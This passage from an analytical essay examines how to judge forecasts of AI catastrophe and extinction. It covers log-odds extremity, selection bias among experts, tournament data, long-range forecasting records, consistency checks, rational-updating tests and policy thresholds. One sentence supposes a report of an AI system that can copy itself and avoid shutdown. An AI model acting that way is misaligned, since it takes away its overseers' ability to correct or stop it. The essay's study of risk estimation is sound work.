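The sceptics' forecast of 0.12% is far more extreme than the concerned group's 20% if extremity is measured from 50%, which has log odds of 0. The forecasts have log odds of −6.7 and −1.4 respectively. But if extremity is measured from a base rate of 1 in 10,000, with log odds of −9.2, the concerned group's forecast is more extreme. The two are equally extreme when measured from 1.7%, which is halfway between them in log odds.

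The pivot also determines how to correct the estimates. Suppose both groups had the same recalibration slope as Ruth, 0.63:

| Stated probability | Corrected towards 50% | Corrected towards 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 29% | 1.4% |

One pivot raises both estimates, and the other lowers both. Nobody knows either group's slope for questions like this, so neither column is a usable forecast. The table does show why calling one side's probabilities "too extreme" doesn't establish whether they should be higher or lower unless the critic names a pivot and defends it.

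In effect, the groups started from different base rates. The sceptics relied on the fact that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after more intelligent ones arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. Both patterns are real, and people who disagree about which one AI fits will disagree about the base rate before they look at any evidence about particular AI systems.

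### How each side could be wrong

The best reason to think the sceptics' forecasts are too low is that most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who usually start from past rates of change and have underestimated AI progress by more than experts did. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with several theoretical steps, which is often wise because any step could be wrong. But the arguments that an unprecedented danger exists will be mainly theoretical until the danger is close, so someone who waits for demonstrations will react late if the theory is right.

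The concerned side has a selection problem, because people who think AI is unlikely to kill anyone seldom spend their careers on the risk. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists have estimates centred on 1%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log odds, and only those above 10% join the field. About 55 people join, and their median estimate is 15%. The median in a survey of the field would then be 15 times the median in a survey of all 1,000, even if their estimates differed only because of chance variation in first impressions.

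In the tournament, about 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Experts were also more likely to drop out (51%, compared with 19%), so those who stayed could be less representative of the original group. These selection effects don't prove the experts wrong, however. Some people joined the field because they had studied the arguments and found them good, and researchers can't use a survey to distinguish them from people who were simply inclined to worry.

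Anchoring could have affected either group. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and someone with no firm view might well have stayed near that figure. The answer format may also matter. The public's answers showed that people can give much higher estimates of extinction when asked for a percentage than when asked for a "1 in X" chance, though nobody has measured this effect on these two groups.

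Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report a further sign of bias in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people would be. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when any embarrassing feedback is a long way off.

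The pattern also has an innocent explanation. Someone can believe that AI will become dangerous late and suddenly without expecting anything unusual in the next two years, just as a doctor who thinks a patient has a slow, fatal illness may agree with a more optimistic colleague about how the patient will feel next week. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to excuse, but it is a mistake about people and doesn't show who is right about AI.

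### Whether a good short-run record helps

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so people cannot choose a side by trusting the more accurate forecasters.

The result does not rule out a weak correlation between skill and belief. With 169 participants, a true correlation of zero would usually produce a measured one between −0.15 and 0.15. If half of the variation in short-run scores is luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.2, which the study would probably have detected. A true correlation of 0.1 would appear as 0.07 and be indistinguishable from zero. Among 30 AI specialists alone, the study could easily miss even a moderate correlation.

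A clear correlation would not have settled the question either, because skill at predicting next year's hydrogen price may have little to do with skill at predicting how powerful AI systems will behave in 2080. The questions that resolve in 2030 will be more useful because they look further ahead, but the same doubt will apply to them.

The tournament gave participants reciprocal scores for how well they predicted each other's forecasts, and those who scored best gave lower estimates of extinction caused by AI by 2100. AI specialists in the top fifth gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI specialists. Superforecasters in the top fifth gave a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Hadshar and the institute suggest that the lower estimates deserve more weight if people with better reciprocal scores are also more accurate in general.

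This evidence is weak, partly because the top fifth of specialists was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known and argued with before. Worried participants also overestimated how worried other people were, so they would have scored badly on this measure whether or not they were right about AI.

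### Forecasts over 25 years

There is very little evidence on forecasts that reach decades ahead. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, others were hard to check against the historical record, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

The main exception began as a sideline to Tetlock's work on political experts. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last forecast period ended in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts of which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion, and which countries' borders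 would change.

Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists, but they were no better at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where expertise had not helped in the short run. These results are mildly encouraging because they suggest that knowledge of some subjects stays useful over decades, and that shorter forecasts may help to identify those subjects.

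Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study had few participants, a crude definition of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They required that between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years, so that there were some events to predict but not too many. The study also examined who forecast better, and better forecasts can still be badly calibrated.

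They then rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. So the results of even a study covering many countries can depend on one or two large events, and with AI catastrophe there may only ever be one event to score.

The results also carry over poorly to AI because nobody has yet seen it cause a catastrophe of the kind the tournament described, whereas specialists in 1988 could study how several countries had already built nuclear weapons. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* says that the tournament's long-range forecasts read more like opinion polls than predictions. That is fair in that the forecasts have no track record, but organisers can still check whether a forecaster's opinions contradict each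 other.

### Do the numbers fit together?

Probabilities for the same event by different deadlines must be consistent. An event that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050, so the probability for 2050 can't be lower. But one participant in the 2022 tournament recalled people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

A stricter check is to ask forecasters for a conditional probability and compare it with the one their other forecasts imply. The superforecasters' medians for an AI catastrophe were 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. If nothing has happened by 2050, the chance for the next 50 years should be (2.13 − 0.73) / (100 − 0.73), or about 1.4%. For the AI specialists, whose medians were 5% and 12%, it should be about 7.4%. An organiser could ask a random half of each group for this conditional probability. If the superforecasters answered 5%, they would have to change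 at least one of their three numbers to make them consistent.

People make predictable mistakes when they add up risk over time. If the yearly chance *f* of an event is constant and each year is independent, the chance of at least one event in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

A constant 1% yearly risk becomes 63% over a century. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. Tetlock and colleagues note that people are well known to underestimate how fast risk accumulates. This could make someone's forecast for 2100 far too low even if their forecast for next year was right. The formula alone is not a fair test of AI forecasts, because few people think the yearly risk from AI is constant, but the conditional question works for any pattern of risk.

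Forecasts for separate causes should also fit the total. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered and natural diseases | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of these | 8.0% | 0.47% |
| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

The superforecasters' estimates for named causes of catastrophe fit their total quite well, leaving about one percentage point for everything else. Their extinction estimates are stranger, because more than half of the total has no named cause, and that portion is larger than the estimate for AI. They may have been allowing for dangers nobody has thought of, or many may have put the total at 1% simply because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero.

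We can't tell which is the case from the medians, because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians, and the disease figures come from a separate survey done after the tournament. The institute could check properly by adding up each person's own answers.

A survey after the tournament nearly provided another test. The superforecasters who answered it had put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.225%. They put the probability of extinction at 1% if artificial general intelligence, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. If AI could cause extinction only in that case, their answers imply about a 22.5% chance that such AI arrives by 2070. If they had separately put that chance at 60%, their answers would conflict.

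The later question asked about extinction from any cause, so the comparison is not a useful check. If AI accounts for only half of the 1% chance of extinction, the implied chance of artificial general intelligence rises to 45%.

Forecasts conditional on near-term events can test whether people revise their views as they said they would. Suppose a sceptic says in advance that her probability of AI catastrophe will rise from 1% to 3.4% if METR reports an AI system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If METR reports one and she stays at 1%, she should be able to name other news that reassured her. Panels rarely ask people for such commitments, though asking takes almost no effort.

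Passing these tests is weak evidence that a forecast is good. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is impossible can answer 0% to every version of the question and never contradict herself. The tests are most useful for finding people who haven't thought their numbers through.

### How much a forecast should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, give a test that uses only the changes in a person's forecast. It is based on the idea that a rational forecaster who changes her mind a lot should, on average, also become much more certain.

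They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0 at certainty. Let *p*₀ be the forecast now and *p*₁ the forecast after the next piece of news. For a rational forecaster,

expected (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − expected *p*₁(1 − *p*₁).

The left side is the expected squared movement, and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. A rational forecaster can't expect her forecast to rise or fall, because if she did she would change it now. So the average of *p*₁ is *p*₀, and both sides equal the average of *p*₁² minus *p*₀². The equality also holds over many steps if the squared movements are added up.

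Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 25% chance of alarming news next year, which would raise her forecast to 50%, and a 75% chance of reassuring news, which would lower it to 10%.

| News | Chance | New forecast | Squared movement | Fall in *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 25% | 50% | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Reassuring | 75% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
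| Average | | 20% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

On average, the movement in her forecast matches the fall in her uncertainty, as it should, but the two don't match in either row. After alarming news, her forecast has moved a long way and she is less certain, which looks like overreaction. After reassuring news, she is much more certain but her forecast has hardly moved, which looks like stubbornness. She was rational in both cases, so the path of one person's forecasts proves very little about whether that person is updating rationally.

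The test is easy to misuse on a single small change in a forecast, because the result then depends mostly on the direction of the change. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, a squared movement of 0.0025, while uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), fell by 0.0275. This could be misread as showing that they moved far too little. If the median had risen to 30% instead, the squared movement would have been the same, but uncertainty would have risen by 0.0225.

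Longer records are more informative. Someone who starts at 20% can expect her squared movements to total no more than 0.16 over her whole life, because that is her initial uncertainty (0.2 × 0.8). If she moves to 40% and back twice, her squared movements already total 0.16, but she is no more certain than when she began. This can happen to a rational person, but if the average member of a panel does it on many unrelated questions, the panel is overreacting to news or answering erratically.

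Lower forecasts can be expected to move less. A sceptic at 0.12% can expect the squared changes in her forecast to total about 0.0012, and a single scare that takes her to 5% and back produces about four times that. If she is rational, she should think she has at most a 2.4% chance of ever reaching 5% (0.12 divided by 5). A sceptic who can easily imagine being at 5% next year should raise her forecast today.

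Adding people helps less than it would on unrelated questions, because forecasters of AI risk all hear the same news. The test also can't identify the cause of a failure, because forecasts move too much both when people's answers contain random error and when people overreact to evidence.

An organiser could start now by asking a panel for the same forecast every few months, with a fixed deadline such as "by 2100". A rolling deadline such as "within the next 75 years" would change the event being forecast each time. Running the test on the panel's short-run questions as well would show whether its members generally overreact, and would draw on many more separate pieces of news.

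### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to arrive at a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but AI has never caused human extinction. The second is to calculate from well-tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path, but there is no comparable theory of AI catastrophe. The third is subjective judgement, and they argue that without data or theory to support it, the resulting number is a feeling presented with unwarranted precision.

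They accept that some people forecast ordinary events well, but argue that nobody can measure this skill for very rare or unique events. This argument is strong because distinguishing a 1% risk from a 3% risk would take 300 resolved questions about AI catastrophes, and nobody has close to that many. They also suspect that selection inflates the published estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a median expert estimate of 3% is a weak reason. They still recommend policies to address the risk, provided these are compatible with a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development that make sense only if the risk is high.

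Forecasts of one-off events can be defended on the grounds that every event is unique in some respect, yet forecasters have been reasonably well calibrated across hundreds of different elections, wars and treaties. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) adds that a number states a belief more clearly than a word such as "unlikely" and doesn't imply that much evidence lies behind it. These are good reasons to state probabilities but weaker reasons to rely on them, because the good track records come from questions that resolved within about a year and mostly didn't involve tiny probabilities.

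A more practical reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. Suppose a safety measure would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of AI catastrophe by a tenth, and the government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%. A minister who rejects it because the numbers are unreliable is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%.

Unreliable estimates do the least harm when every serious estimate falls on the same side of the threshold for acting. In this example, both the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% are high enough to justify the measure, so the government doesn't need to know which group is right. If the measure cost $1 trillion, the risk would have to exceed 10% to justify it, and the choice would depend entirely on which group the government believed.

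Some of the sceptics reasoned similarly. One thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of several, but both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among efforts to avoid catastrophic risks. However, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first in one survey that asked them to divide $50 billion from scratch.

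Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the example simply assumes the numbers that are hardest to estimate. Nobody has shown that a given measure would cut the risk by a tenth, and some measures might increase it. If humanity's survival is valued highly enough, almost any probability above zero would justify almost any cost. A 1 in 10,000 risk fails the test if avoiding the catastrophe is worth $100 trillion and passes if it is worth $10 quadrillion. A government that uses this kind of calculation should therefore publish its assumptions about costs, benefits and effectiveness as well as the probability, and say which of them would reverse the decision if wrong.
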